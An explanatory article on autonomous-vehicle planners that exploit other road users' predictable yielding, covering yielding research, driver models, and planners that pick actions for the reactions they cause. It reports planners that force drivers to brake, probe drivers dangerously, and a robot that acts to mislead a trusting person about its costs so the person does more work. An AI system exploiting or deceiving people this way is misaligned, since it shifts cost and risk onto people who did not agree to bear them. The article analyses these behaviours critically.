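# Driving policies that exploit other road users' predictable yielding behaviour

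## Giving way on the road, and when relying on it becomes exploitation

An autonomous vehicle is a car, van or lorry driven by software. It shares the road with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, who mostly yield when someone pushes in, by slowing down, stopping, waiting or leaving space. Software can learn to predict this yielding from recordings of traffic, or calculate it from a model of how drivers behave. The vehicle can then get through busy traffic with manoeuvres that work only because somebody else gives way, such as merging into a gap that is too short unless the driver behind brakes. Some reliance of this kind is ordinary driving, because a car that never counted on others to yield would wait a very long time to join a busy road and hold up the people queuing behind it. Reliance becomes exploitation when a vehicle makes progress by imposing braking, delay and risk on people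 who were entitled to go first.

### How an autonomous vehicle decides what to do

For more than two decades, most developers built driving software as a chain of separate parts, which Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) describe in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) collect raw data. A localisation step compares the data with a map to work out where the vehicle is. Perception software finds and classifies nearby objects and estimates their positions and speeds, and prediction software forecasts where each will go over the next several seconds. The planner then chooses how the ego vehicle (the autonomous vehicle under study) will move over the next few seconds. Control software turns that choice into steering, throttle and braking.

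*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) divides planning into path planning (finding a way from origin to destination), then behaviour planning, then motion planning. Behaviour planning covers choices such as whether to merge now or wait, and it often uses probabilities because traffic can develop in several ways. It may have to estimate the chance that the driver behind will brake. If the software treats braking as almost certain, it will rate a tight merge as about as safe as a merge into an empty lane.

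Many developers have since moved to end-to-end systems, in which one neural network learns to turn sensor data into driving commands. As *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out, these systems still have internal structure, so one can discuss what they predict and plan. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common way to train them. The network first learns to copy human driving. It then goes through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score and often takes place in simulation.

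Whether engineers write it or a network learns it, the rule by which a vehicle chooses its actions from what it perceives is its policy. The objective is the score that the policy or the planner tries to improve. In a planner it usually takes the form of a cost to keep low. The planner considers a sequence of actions over the next N time steps, adds up a penalty for each step,

total cost = c₀ + c₁ + … + c₍N−1₎,

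and picks the sequence with the smallest total. It carries out the first step, looks at the road again and repeats the calculation.

*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) simulated a car whose objective covered its own safety, speed, comfort and distance to its goal, planning one second ahead in steps of a tenth of a second. The car merged so closely in front of a simulated human driver that the driver had to brake. At a junction, it turned left immediately across an oncoming car, which also had to brake. The software was working as designed, since its objective did not penalise making other drivers brake. Nebot and Berrio Perez's list of rewards for reinforcement learning includes safety margins, smoothness, legality and correct yielding by the vehicle itself, but not braking by the driver behind.

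### Right of way and courtesy

Right of way is the legal priority of one road user over another at a given place and moment. In Britain it exists only as the other road user's duty to give way. The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* sets out when to give way but does not give anyone a right of way. A driver changing lane should first check that the move will not force another road user to change course or speed. Under The Highway Code's *Using the road*, drivers should not overtake where someone else would have to swerve or slow down, and should not join a road until there is a large enough gap. Much of this is advice. Breaking a rule is an offence in itself only if the rule contains the word MUST, although the Highway Code can be used as evidence in court.

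A driver on the main road who slows to let a car out of a side street does so out of courtesy rather than duty, since the law gives the main-road driver priority. The other driver may accept the offer but may not presume it. Under Germany's road code, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung* (2013), people with priority must waive it when the traffic situation demands, but others may rely on the waiver only once they have reached an understanding with the person making it. British drivers are similarly advised never to take flashing headlights as an invitation to proceed.

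A planner cannot determine from traffic law alone how much yielding people expect of one another, because custom also shapes those expectations. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022) separates legal norms from social norms and notes that traffic rules do not always settle what a driver should do. Following the rules strictly can even confuse other drivers, who may wonder why an autonomous vehicle is not moving if it waits a full three seconds at every stop sign. Customs also vary from place to place. One expert interviewed for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) observed that Dutch and American cyclists may behave differently at pedestrian crossings while sharing the same wish to avoid harm.

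### A working definition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them, using their vulnerability for one's own benefit. The word "unfair" is needed because a chess player who attacks a weak defence also takes advantage of an opponent but does nothing wrong. Exploitation is harmful when it leaves the victim worse off than before, and worse off than they were entitled to be. Other road users are vulnerable because they do not want a crash and will brake to prevent one, even when it would be someone else's fault.

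Applied to driving, this gives a working definition. A policy exploits another road user's yielding when it produces manoeuvres that meet three conditions:

1. The plan succeeds only if another road user yields.
2. That person had priority, or has to yield more than law or custom asks.
3. That person bears a cost and gets nothing in return.

"Succeeds" in the first condition has to mean more than avoiding contact. A manoeuvre that leaves two cars a metre apart at motorway speed has not succeeded until one of them drops back. The burden in the third condition can be braking, delay, added risk or discomfort. It needs a baseline for comparison, such as what would have happened without the ego vehicle.

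The second condition depends on who had priority before the manoeuvre began. British drivers should hold back if someone pulls out in front of them at a junction, and should drop back to a two-second gap if an overtaking car pulls into the space ahead. These duties arise after the intrusion and exist to limit the damage, so a developer would be wrong to argue that a bad merge required nothing extra because the driver who gave way was following the rules.

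None of the conditions includes intent. Steiner (2017) argues in *Exploitation, Intentionality and Injustice* that, insofar as exploitation is a form of injustice, exploitative acts need not be intentional, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the relevance of motives as an open question. For driving software, a definition that required intent would be nearly useless, because a planner that minimises a cost function may cut people off without representing this as taking advantage of them, and its engineers may never have considered the matter. The driver behind brakes just as hard whether or not the exploitation was intended. Repetition does matter. A policy that produces the same bad merge whenever the same gap appears has made a practice of it, unlike a single bad merge after a sensor misjudges a speed, which is an error.

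### Hard cases

**Alternating merges.** When a lane closes in slow traffic, a car in the closing lane can continue only if someone in the open lane lets it in, which satisfies the first condition. The second condition is normally not met. Germany's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung* requires drivers in the open lane to let the blocked vehicles in one at a time, immediately before the narrowing. In Britain, merging in turn is only recommended, and only at very low speed. An ego vehicle that takes its turn exploits nobody. If it follows the car ahead into the same opening, one driver has to let in two cars instead of the customary one. The custom also doesn't justify forcing a merge at motorway speed.

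Under the Highway Code chapter *Road users requiring extra care*, drivers should give priority to buses when they can do so safely, especially when a bus signals to leave a stop. A bus driver who signals and waits for a car that has time to slow is therefore relying on an allowance in the rules. But signalling does not give the bus priority, so a bus driver who pulls out in front of a car too close to slow gently goes beyond that allowance. The allowance does not cover an autonomous taxi leaving the kerb.

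**Creeping through a crowd.** This case is harder because the vehicle may have priority. The Scottish Law Commission, in a joint 2018 consultation with its counterpart for England and Wales, noted that a human driver with right of way might edge forward through people crossing in front. It asked whether an automated vehicle should ever do the same, given that a pedestrian who stays put risks injury. Where pedestrians have priority, as on a zebra crossing, creeping forward is exploitation under the definition because it forces them to give up their turn. British drivers should not harass people on a crossing by edging forward. When a crowd is drifting across an open road, creeping slowly may stay within what custom allows. But the same movement towards people gathered round a casualty would be indefensible, and the Commission doubted that software could always distinguish the two situations.

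Other road users can also exploit the vehicle, and the definition still applies with the roles swapped. If pedestrians know that the vehicle always stops, they can step out whenever they like and delay its passengers. Drivers may do something similar. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) cites a field experiment by Soni and colleagues in which people accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely around an autonomous vehicle. Soni's team attributed this to people exploiting the vehicle's defensive policy.

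At 25 m/s (90 km/h), a two-second safety gap is 50 m long. If a 5 m car travelling at the same speed moves into the middle of it, nobody has to brake at once, but the driver behind now has only 22.5 m, or 0.9 s, of room. Once both cars have restored a two-second gap, that driver is 55 m further back than before and will arrive 2.2 s later. In dense traffic most people would put up with this as part of sharing a road, and whether custom allows it is a judgement call. Outside built-up areas, German law requires long vehicle combinations to leave room for an overtaking car to pull in, except where there is more than one lane in their direction. The case against the ego vehicle is stronger if its policy regularly picks the longest gaps, because the most careful drivers then lose time most often.

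**Stopping in a lane.** A driverless taxi that stops in a live lane to collect a passenger relies on everyone behind it to stop or go round. Drivers going round must normally let oncoming traffic through first, so people who had a clear lane now have to wait. British law forbids leaving a vehicle where it causes unnecessary obstruction, and using hazard lights does not excuse illegal parking. If there was free kerb space 50 m further on, the stop meets all three conditions. A vehicle that breaks down in the same spot may hold up just as many people, but its driving policy did not select the stop to gain an advantage.

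### A merge that depends on the driver behind

An invented example illustrates the dependence. The ego vehicle, travelling at 17 m/s (61 km/h), merges 10 m ahead of another car (the follower) doing 25 m/s (90 km/h), and then holds its speed. The follower has priority in its lane and no room to swerve.

The follower is closing at 8 m/s and is 10 m away. The least constant braking that avoids contact is the closing speed squared divided by twice the distance, or 8²/(2 × 10) = 3.2 m/s². This assumes the follower brakes at the instant of the merge. Drivers take time to react, and a delay of t seconds shrinks the gap by 8t metres, so the required braking becomes 8²/(2 × (10 − 8t)).

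| Follower's reaction delay | Gap left when braking starts | Least braking that avoids contact |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 10 m | 3.2 m/s² |
| 0.5 s | 6 m | 5.3 m/s² |
| 1 s | 2 m | 16 m/s² |
| 1.25 s | 0 m | Contact before braking starts |

No ordinary car can brake at 16 m/s². The simulation by Sun and colleagues capped braking at the full-scale equivalent of 10 m/s², and at that limit the follower has 0.85 s to react. Counting even the successful cases as successes favours the ego vehicle, because they end with the bumpers just short of touching. To keep a 2 m gap, a follower that reacted instantly would need to brake at 4 m/s².

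All three conditions hold. The cars would collide if the follower didn't brake, the follower had priority, and it has to brake hard and lose its safety gap without getting anything in return. The ego vehicle gains little by not waiting, because if each car is 4.5 m long, the follower would have been completely past in about 2.4 s. The same merge could also have been gentler. If the ego vehicle had accelerated at 2 m/s² from the moment it moved over, a follower with a one-second delay would have needed to brake at 4 m/s² instead of 16 m/s².

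The planned merge is safe only if the follower is alert, though. A planner that assumes a half-second reaction time will predict a firm but manageable stop, but the same merge ends in a crash if the follower glances at a mirror for a second.

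## How reliably people give way, and how researchers model it

Measured rates of giving way range from 3% to more than 90%. They depend on who has to yield, who benefits, how fast everyone is going and what the road looks like, so a planner cannot use a single figure to predict what the driver behind will do.

### Merging

In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) studied 990 merges by nine pairs of drivers. Each driver saw the two merging roads from above and controlled one car's speed but not its steering. Neither car had right of way. In all 11 starting arrangements, the cars would collide if both held their speed. The researchers told drivers to hold their speed but avoid a crash.

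The drivers' positions determined who went first in most of these conflicts. The drivers had different positions or speeds in ten of the arrangements, and in five of those the same driver went first every time, in every pair. When neither driver had an advantage, each went first about half the time. Collisions occurred in 28 merges (2.8%), although both drivers were watching and faced a 20-second penalty for crashing.

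In real traffic, the main-road driver behind a car merging from a slip road rarely changes lane to make room. Holley, D'sa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling the Lane-Change Reactions to Merging Vehicles for Highway On-Ramp Simulations*, examined 4,113 main-road drivers who had a merging car within 60 m for more than five seconds. They found that 2.3% of the American drivers and 7.8% of the German ones moved over. The sites also differed, so the gap between countries may not be cultural. Drivers who stayed in lane could make room only by changing speed, and they include both those who slowed and those who made no room.

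Drivers can also refuse more often than they yield. *A Game Theory-Based Approach for Modeling Autonomous Vehicle Behavior* describes a small simulator test of lane changes in congested city traffic, in which the driver behind refused 11 of 16 requests to move in.

### Left turns, crossings and narrow passages

Researchers call the decision to use a gap in traffic "gap acceptance". In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula (2022) recorded 16 drivers making 1,878 left turns across the path of an oncoming car in a simulator. The car appeared 90, 120 or 150 m away and was 4, 5 or 6 seconds from arriving. Drivers waited for the car to pass in 53% of the turns. When it was 90 m and 4 seconds away, they turned ahead of it only 11 times in roughly 200.

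They went more often when the car was further away, even when it would arrive just as soon. Pedestrians behave similarly. In *Modeling Pedestrian Crossing Behavior* (2024), they were more likely to cross in front of cars doing 30 mph than cars doing 25 mph. A car that will arrive in 4 seconds is 54 m away at the higher speed and 45 m away at the lower one, and the extra distance seems to reassure people. A planner that uses only arrival time will therefore overestimate how often people yield to a fast vehicle.

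Whether drivers stop for pedestrians varies even more. *Large Language Models for Pedestrian Safety* (2025) gives these rates for crossings without traffic lights:

| Circumstance | Share of drivers who yielded |
|---|---:|
| Oncoming car yields | 75% |
| Oncoming car does not yield | 3% |
| Speed limit 30 mph | 44% |
| Speed limit 35 mph | 25% |
| Crossing marked with two solid white lines | 69% |
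| Unmarked crossing | 10% |
| Pedestrian with a pushchair or small child | 54% |
| Person on a scooter, or riding or walking a bicycle | 17–25% |

These findings come from comparing places and moments, not from experiments. Drivers yielded 44% of the time on roads without a cycle lane and 8% on roads with one. The gap probably reflects other differences between the roads. In Minnesota, drivers of buses and lorries yielded most often, and drivers of saloon cars and SUVs less often, according to *Identifying built environment factors influencing driver yielding behavior at unsignalized intersections* (2023).

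Road users do not always give way when the law requires it. *Assessment of cyclists yielding to pedestrians at an unsignalized zebra crossing* reports that 41% of cyclists failed to give way at a German crossing filmed by drone, and that their speed was the main predictor of whether they yielded. *A qualitative focus groups study to identify how pedestrians perceive the arrival* cites a count at another zebra crossing, where vehicles did not give way in 34% of cases.

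Pedestrians facing a car are much more consistent. *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024) covers 3,000 trials in which people pressed a button to cross in front of an automated vehicle. When the vehicle did not yield, 92% waited for it to pass, and when it did, over 90% crossed in front of it, but only once it had stopped or nearly stopped. Participants risked no injury, so people at a real kerb may be even more cautious. Most pedestrians can be relied on to wait for a vehicle that keeps coming, including those entitled to cross.

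Evidence is weaker for narrow passages, where one driver has to wait for another to come through. *Cooperative Automated Driving for Bottleneck Scenarios in Mixed Traffic* (2024) used simulated human drivers whose behaviour followed random parameters, so its results rest on an assumed rather than measured willingness to yield.

### Responses to driverless vehicles

People treat automated vehicles differently from human-driven ones, though not all in the same way. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* compared 706 cases of a driver cutting in ahead of a Waymo autonomous vehicle with 3,172 cases ahead of another human driver. The median gap was 7.58 m in front of the Waymo vehicle and 9.57 m in front of a human. When the comparison covered only similar speeds, the gaps were 7.51 m and 9.25 m.

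The shorter gaps were not necessarily more dangerous. In 91% of the cut-ins ahead of the Waymo vehicle, the other car was going at least as fast, so the gap was not closing at that moment. Gaps under 5 m were also rarer in front of the Waymo vehicle (9.1% compared with 14.4%). The recordings cannot show why drivers accepted shorter gaps. They may have been taking advantage of a car that would not block them, or they may have correctly judged that it brakes smoothly.

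Drivers' responses to an automated vehicle seem to depend on whether they recognise it as one. Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, cite field experiments by Zhao and colleagues in which drivers responded differently to an automated vehicle only when they could identify it by sight. They also note that the field test by Soni and colleagues, which found smaller accepted gaps, had only 18 participants. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) cites another research team that attributes drivers' reactions to their trust in the technology rather than to how the vehicle drives.

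Surveys are consistent with the cut-in data. In *Wait or cross?* (2026), 493 respondents to an Australian questionnaire reported a stronger intention to cross in front of automated vehicles than in front of human drivers. Intentions are weaker evidence than behaviour, however, and the behaviour of drivers in a simulator was mixed. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), everyone who noticed that the automated cars behaved differently changed their own driving, but nearly equal numbers sped up to get in front and held back.

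How an automated vehicle drives also affects how people respond to it. Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, found that drivers in a simulator accelerated and braked differently depending on whether the automated vehicle yielded, did not yield or responded to them. A planner that drives assertively may therefore predict people's responses poorly if it relies on data collected around a cautious vehicle.

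### The Intelligent Driver Model

A planner or simulator needs a rule that turns a traffic situation into a predicted response. For a driver following another car, the most widely used is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing introduced in 2000, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*. It gives the driver's acceleration as

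acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²],

where the desired gap is

s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv/(2√(ab)).

Here v is the driver's speed and v₀ is the speed they would choose on an empty road. The term 1 − (v/v₀)^δ makes them accelerate, at no more than a, and falls to zero as they approach v₀. The larger the exponent δ, the closer they get to v₀ before their acceleration drops substantially.

The last term in the bracket is the braking. It compares the desired gap s* with the actual gap s, and because of the square it grows quickly when the actual gap is too short. The desired gap has three parts:

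- s₀ is the space the driver leaves in standing traffic.
- vT is the distance covered in the preferred time gap, T.
- The last part adds room when the driver is closing on the car ahead at speed Δv. It is larger for a driver with a low comfortable braking rate, b.

Suppose a driver is doing 25 m/s when a car doing 22 m/s pulls in 40 m ahead. Holley and colleagues used s₀ = 2 m, T = 1.6 s, a = 0.73 m/s², b = 1.67 m/s² and v₀ = 33.3 m/s, and Treiber and colleagues set δ = 4. The desired gap is then 2 + 40 + 34 = 76 m, and

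acceleration = 0.73 × [1 − 0.32 − (76/40)²] ≈ −2.1 m/s².

If the car ahead holds its speed, avoiding contact requires braking at only 3²/(2 × 40) = 0.11 m/s². The IDM driver brakes about 19 times as hard because the formula also restores a comfortable gap.

For the earlier merge, 10 m ahead and 8 m/s slower, the same formula gives a braking rate of about 128 m/s², which no car can achieve. The IDM avoids collisions by setting braking as high as the situation requires. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model*, point out that this works only within physical braking limits, and that being collision-free makes the model "not suitable for evaluating driving safety".

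Drivers in the basic IDM also don't react to a car that is still in the next lane. *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (2019) adds a cooperation level c between 0 and 1. A main-road driver makes room if the merging car will reach the merge point in less than c times the driver's own time to that point. A driver 4 seconds away makes room for any car due in under 4 seconds if c = 1, but only for one due in under 2 seconds if c = 0.5. At c = 0, the driver ignores the merging car until it passes the merge point but then brakes for it like any other driver, so the car can still force its way in.

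### Gap acceptance as accumulating evidence

An IDM driver responds instantly and always does the same thing in the same situation. Evidence-accumulation models describe a decision that takes time and can go either way. A running total rises with evidence for going and falls with evidence for waiting, with random noise added throughout. The person commits when the total reaches an upper or lower boundary. Zgonnikov and colleagues fitted this version to their left turns:

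dx = α[(TTA + βd) − θ]dt + dW.

Here x is the running total, TTA is the time until the oncoming car arrives, d is the car's distance, and β is the weight the driver gives to distance. The total drifts towards "go" when TTA + βd is above the critical value θ, and towards "stay" when it is below. The factor α sets how strongly the evidence moves the total, and dW is the noise. The boundaries move closer together as the car approaches, so the driver needs less evidence to decide.

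Because of the noise, the same driver may accept a gap one day and refuse an identical gap the next. A planner using this model would get a probability of yielding and a spread of response times instead of one certain reaction. The model reproduced the drivers' choices and response times in the experiment, although it fit one of the 16 drivers poorly.

Braking models often need only one boundary, because they only have to predict when the driver will brake. The usual evidence is looming, the growth of the vehicle ahead in the driver's view. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications on evidence accumulation in traffic. Several comparisons favoured models in which evidence accumulates over models with a fixed reaction time. The half-second and one-second delays in the merge example are therefore simplifications, since a driver's delay depends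 partly on how quickly signs of a conflict build up.

The support for these models has limits. They did not consistently outperform other kinds of model, and most of the publications did not test them on new data. Of the 28 publications, 23 had at least one of the reviewers as a co-author.

### The game of chicken

Two drivers heading for the same space may each wait to see what the other does. Game theorists call this a game of chicken. The table uses the payoffs in *Elements of Game Theory* (2015) and lists the ego vehicle's payoff first. Higher numbers are better.

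| | Other driver yields | Other driver goes |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Ego vehicle yields** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Ego vehicle goes** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

If the ego vehicle is certain to go, the other driver gets 2 by yielding or 1 by crashing, and so yields. The ego vehicle can therefore get 4 by visibly committing itself, for instance by moving its front end across the lane line while accelerating. This works only if the other driver sees the commitment and believes it, and if both vehicles commit, they crash. Conversely, if a car is certain to yield, every other driver has an incentive to go.

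If neither side can commit in advance, the balanced solution is for each to choose at random. If the payoffs are treated as amounts, each side yields half the time and both go in one encounter out of four. If the crash payoff is −100 instead of 1, each yields about 99% of the time and both go about once in 10,600 encounters. A bad enough crash makes yielding very reliable, and the tiny remaining chance of not yielding acts as a threat.

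In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) used a real vehicle to test Sequential Chicken, a version of the game of chicken with many small turns, in which the chance of yielding rises as the two sides get closer. Each of 27 pedestrians made 20 crossings, and the pedestrian went first in 57% of the conflicts. The model fitted their behaviour closely, but only if they valued avoiding a crash at 3 seconds of their time, which is implausibly low for a real collision. The vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 m/s, and a person on board could stop it. Soni and Fox suggest that pedestrians were partly avoiding the discomfort of having the vehicle too close.

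Ordinary lane changes may seldom be games of chicken. Chung and colleagues estimated payoffs for 7,636 real lane changes and rarely found that structure. But their data include only completed lane changes, which leaves out cases where the merging driver backed down. The recordings also contain inaccuracies, so they present the work mainly as a method.

Drivers may be responding to perceived risk rather than weighing payoffs. *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2024) describes drivers as keeping to a plan until the risk they perceive passes a personal threshold, and then changing it. Fitted to the 990 simulator merges, the model produced 29 collisions, compared with 28 for the human drivers. It also reproduced their habit of holding one acceleration for a while before switching to another. A follower who has not yet braked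 may therefore be refusing to yield, or may not have reached the threshold.

### Where predictability ends

The models differ in which kinds of unreliable behaviour they can represent.

| Behaviour | IDM | Evidence accumulation | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention | Omitted | In some versions | Omitted |
| Late reaction | Omitted | Included | Omitted |
| Stubbornness | Only with an added cooperation level | Through the starting point or boundaries | Through payoffs or commitment |
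| Impairment | Omitted | Omitted unless refitted | Omitted |
| Learning from past encounters | Omitted | Mostly omitted | Omitted |

Inattention is the best studied of these. Bontje and colleagues describe a braking model by Svärd and colleagues in which looming is given less weight while the driver is looking away from the road. This improved the fit to real crashes and near-crashes. A driver who is looking away also cannot respond to another vehicle's commitment, so the logic of chicken fails when the ego vehicle is relying on that driver to yield.

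Impairment is a larger gap, because none of the three models has a term for alcohol, drugs or tiredness. Researchers could refit an accumulation model to impaired drivers, but they would need data from such drivers. Zgonnikov's drivers were aged 22 to 34 and Siebinga's averaged 25, and neither experiment had an impaired group.

Stubborn drivers are easier to model than to detect. In *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions*, changing a simulated driver's risk thresholds made that driver more aggressive or more conservative. But on the road, a planner has to estimate an unfamiliar driver's threshold from only a few seconds of movement.

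Repeated encounters can make a measured yielding rate out of date. Soni and Fox had to make three emergency stops, and the pedestrians involved said they had been deliberately testing the person with the stop control. They had learned about a safeguard and changed their behaviour in response. Sequential Chicken cannot represent this because each choice in the model depends only on the current positions.

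It is unclear whether drivers will learn to cooperate or to push in as driverless cars become common. When Chung and colleagues simulated repeated lane changes, cooperation increased whatever the share of automated vehicles. But each simulated driver followed a rule of cooperating with everyone or with no one, so none could learn to push in only on driverless cars.

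## Planners that choose actions for the reactions they cause

A planner that can predict whether a driver will yield can also search for the action that makes the driver yield. Researchers first built such planners to get cars moving in traffic where more cautious software left them stopped.

### The frozen-robot problem

Many planners first forecast where everyone else will go and then find a path around them. The forecast stays the same whatever the ego vehicle does, so the planner in effect assumes that nobody will react to it. In dense traffic, it may find no safe path and leave the vehicle where it is. Roboticists call this the frozen-robot problem, after a 2010 paper by Trautman and Krause on robots in crowds. *INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026) points out that more accurate forecasts do not solve the problem, because the planner still does not account for how other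 people will react to its plan.

In *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic*, Isele (2019) studied merges where the gap is shorter than the car trying to enter it. The simulated cars were 4.8 m long, and gaps in the densest traffic averaged 2.4 m. A planner that looks for an existing gap can wait indefinitely in such traffic, because a big enough gap appears only if another driver opens one. Isele's planner instead estimates how willing each driver is to yield. It starts with the same estimate for everyone, moves towards a gap and revises the estimate according to what the driver does, while making sure it can still return to its own lane.

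### Putting the driver inside the calculation

*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) presents a more general method, which *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) describes in full. It first treats the car and a human driver as players in a game, each with a reward to maximise. Solving the whole game would take too long, and it may have several solutions with no way to tell which one the driver has in mind. People also don't solve such games in everyday traffic. The method therefore assumes that the driver takes the car's plan as fixed and responds in the way that maximises the driver's own reward.

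The planner then works in four steps:

1. **Learn what drivers want.** Researchers record people driving in a simulator. Inverse reinforcement learning then works backwards from their behaviour to a reward function that would explain it, such as one that favours speed and penalises coming close to other cars.
2. **Predict the response to a candidate plan.** If u_R is the car's planned steering and acceleration, the driver's predicted response is

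   u_H*(u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H).

   Here x is the current situation, u_H is what the driver does, and R_H is the driver's learned reward over the next few moments.
3. **Choose the plan with the best outcome for the car.** The car has its own reward, R_R, and picks

   u_R* = the u_R that maximises R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(u_R)).

4. **Carry out the first step, look again and repeat.**

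The optimisation is nested because testing a plan in step 3 requires solving step 2 for that plan. Economists call this leader-follower structure a Stackelberg game. The car leads, knowing how the driver will respond, and the driver follows without trying to influence the car. The method also assumes that the driver can tell what the car is about to do, which is plausible only over a short period. Sadigh accepts that this model of the driver would fail in adversarial situations.

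To improve a plan, the planner calculates how its reward changes when the plan changes slightly:

dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H) × (∂u_H*/∂u_R).

The first term is the direct effect of the car's movement. The second is the effect of changing what the driver does, which is how much the driver's actions change with the plan multiplied by how much the car gains from that change. A planner that treats people as moving obstacles has only the first term.

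### What the planner did to drivers

Sadigh tested the method in three scenarios. In each, one version of the car had a reward for going fast and avoiding collisions, and another had an extra reward for affecting the driver in a particular way.

| Effect rewarded | What the car did |
|---|---|
| Driver slows down | Merged in front, anticipating that the driver would brake |
| Driver moves left or right | Blocked two lanes so that the driver moved to a third |
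| Driver goes first at a four-way stop | Reversed slightly |

Ten licensed drivers then faced both versions in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. They drove more slowly when the car aimed to slow them down (F(1,160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001) and moved to the intended side when it aimed to shift them sideways (F(2,227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001). They also went first at the junction more often when the car was rewarded for getting them to do so (χ²(1,129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001). These effects are unlikely to be due to chance, but the statistics don't measure how much the drivers slowed down. Real drivers followed the predicted movements less closely than simulated drivers did.

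The study shows that a planner can steer people towards an effect its designers have chosen. Because the car had an explicit reward for each effect, the study does not show that an ordinary objective would lead to the same behaviour. Elsewhere in the same work, Sadigh and colleagues did find evidence of this, as the car also merged in front of a person simply to reach its own goal faster. On a poster about the method, they contrast this with a car that treats the driver as a moving obstacle and merges behind instead.

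Dragan (2017) reports in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* that a car in a simulator study earned a significantly higher reward when it planned for people's responses than when it treated people as obstacles. The reward measures the car's success, so this result doesn't show how the human drivers fared.

Sadigh also had the planner probe drivers to find out whether they were paying attention. This version adds a reward for reducing its uncertainty about the driver:

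reward = λ × (uncertainty before − uncertainty after) + ordinary reward.

A larger λ makes the car do more to provoke an informative reaction. It nudged into a human driver's lane, braked lightly in front of them or inched into a junction. In a test, eight people each drove both attentively and while playing a game on a phone, and the car told the two states apart more accurately by probing than by observing passively. If the driver seemed distracted, the car then moved back or stopped. But probing makes attentive drivers react just so that the car can learn something, and Sadigh reports that in some cases the car came dangerously close to the other vehicle or hit it.

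### Why this objective leads to exploitation

A small invented example shows how the planner's calculation can produce exploitation. Suppose the ego vehicle pushes into a lane with force p, and the driver behind brakes with force b, both in arbitrary units. The driver dislikes both braking and a short gap, so their reward is −b² − (p − b)². The driver's best response is b = p/2. The ego vehicle gains p by pushing in but loses (p − b)² because the short gap is dangerous for it too.

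| What the planner does | Push, p | Braking, b | Ego vehicle's reward | Driver's reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Assumes the driver will not react | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.44 | −0.13 |
| Plans for the driver's response | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −2.00 |
| Plans for the response and counts the driver's loss as its own | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.56 | −0.22 |

A planner that ignores reactions pushes gently, because it predicts that it will bear all the danger. A planner that includes the driver's response pushes four times as hard, because the driver's braking removes half of the shortfall in the gap. This makes the driver's loss 16 times as large. The planner in the last row also uses the driver's response and still does better than the one that ignores it, but the driver loses far less than in the second row. The harm in the second row therefore comes from leaving the driver's loss out of the objective,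 and a courtesy term would correct that omission.

Careful drivers fare worst. If the driver puts twice as much weight on avoiding a short gap, the planner in the second row raises its push from 2 to 4.5, and the driver brakes at 3 instead of 1. The planner pushes harder because a driver who cares more about avoiding a collision brakes more dependably.

Sadigh and colleagues' method has the same structure. It uses the driver's reward, R_H, only to predict what the driver will do. The car's own reward, R_R, covers its speed and avoiding collisions. The driver's braking helps with both, because it clears the lane and prevents the crash. If the driver had priority and gets nothing in return, the merge meets all three conditions for exploitation.

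### People who trust the machine

The 2016 planner influences what people do by changing the situation in front of them, but a robot can also influence what they believe about it. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) studied a person who does not know the robot's objective and must infer it from the robot's actions. A trusting person assumes that the robot acts as it would if the person already knew its objective, and does not consider that the robot may have chosen an action to create an impression.

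In one example, a robot and a person set a table. They have two turns, and each can carry up to two plates per turn, though not at the same time as the other. Each plate on the table at the end adds 1 to both the robot's and the person's reward. Carrying u plates in a turn subtracts 0.2u² from the robot's reward or 0.25u² from the person's.

| How the robot models the person | Robot carries | Person carries | Robot's reward | Person's reward |
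|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Knows the robot's objective | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Will believe anything about the objective | 0, then 0 | 2, then 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Trusting | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

With a trusting person, the robot carries one plate and stops. The person concludes that carrying plates is hard for the robot, and fetches two. If the person first considered every cost from 0 to 1.5 equally likely, they now estimate the robot's cost at 0.67 instead of the true 0.2. Compared with the first row, the robot gains 0.4, the person loses 2, and three plates reach the table instead of four.

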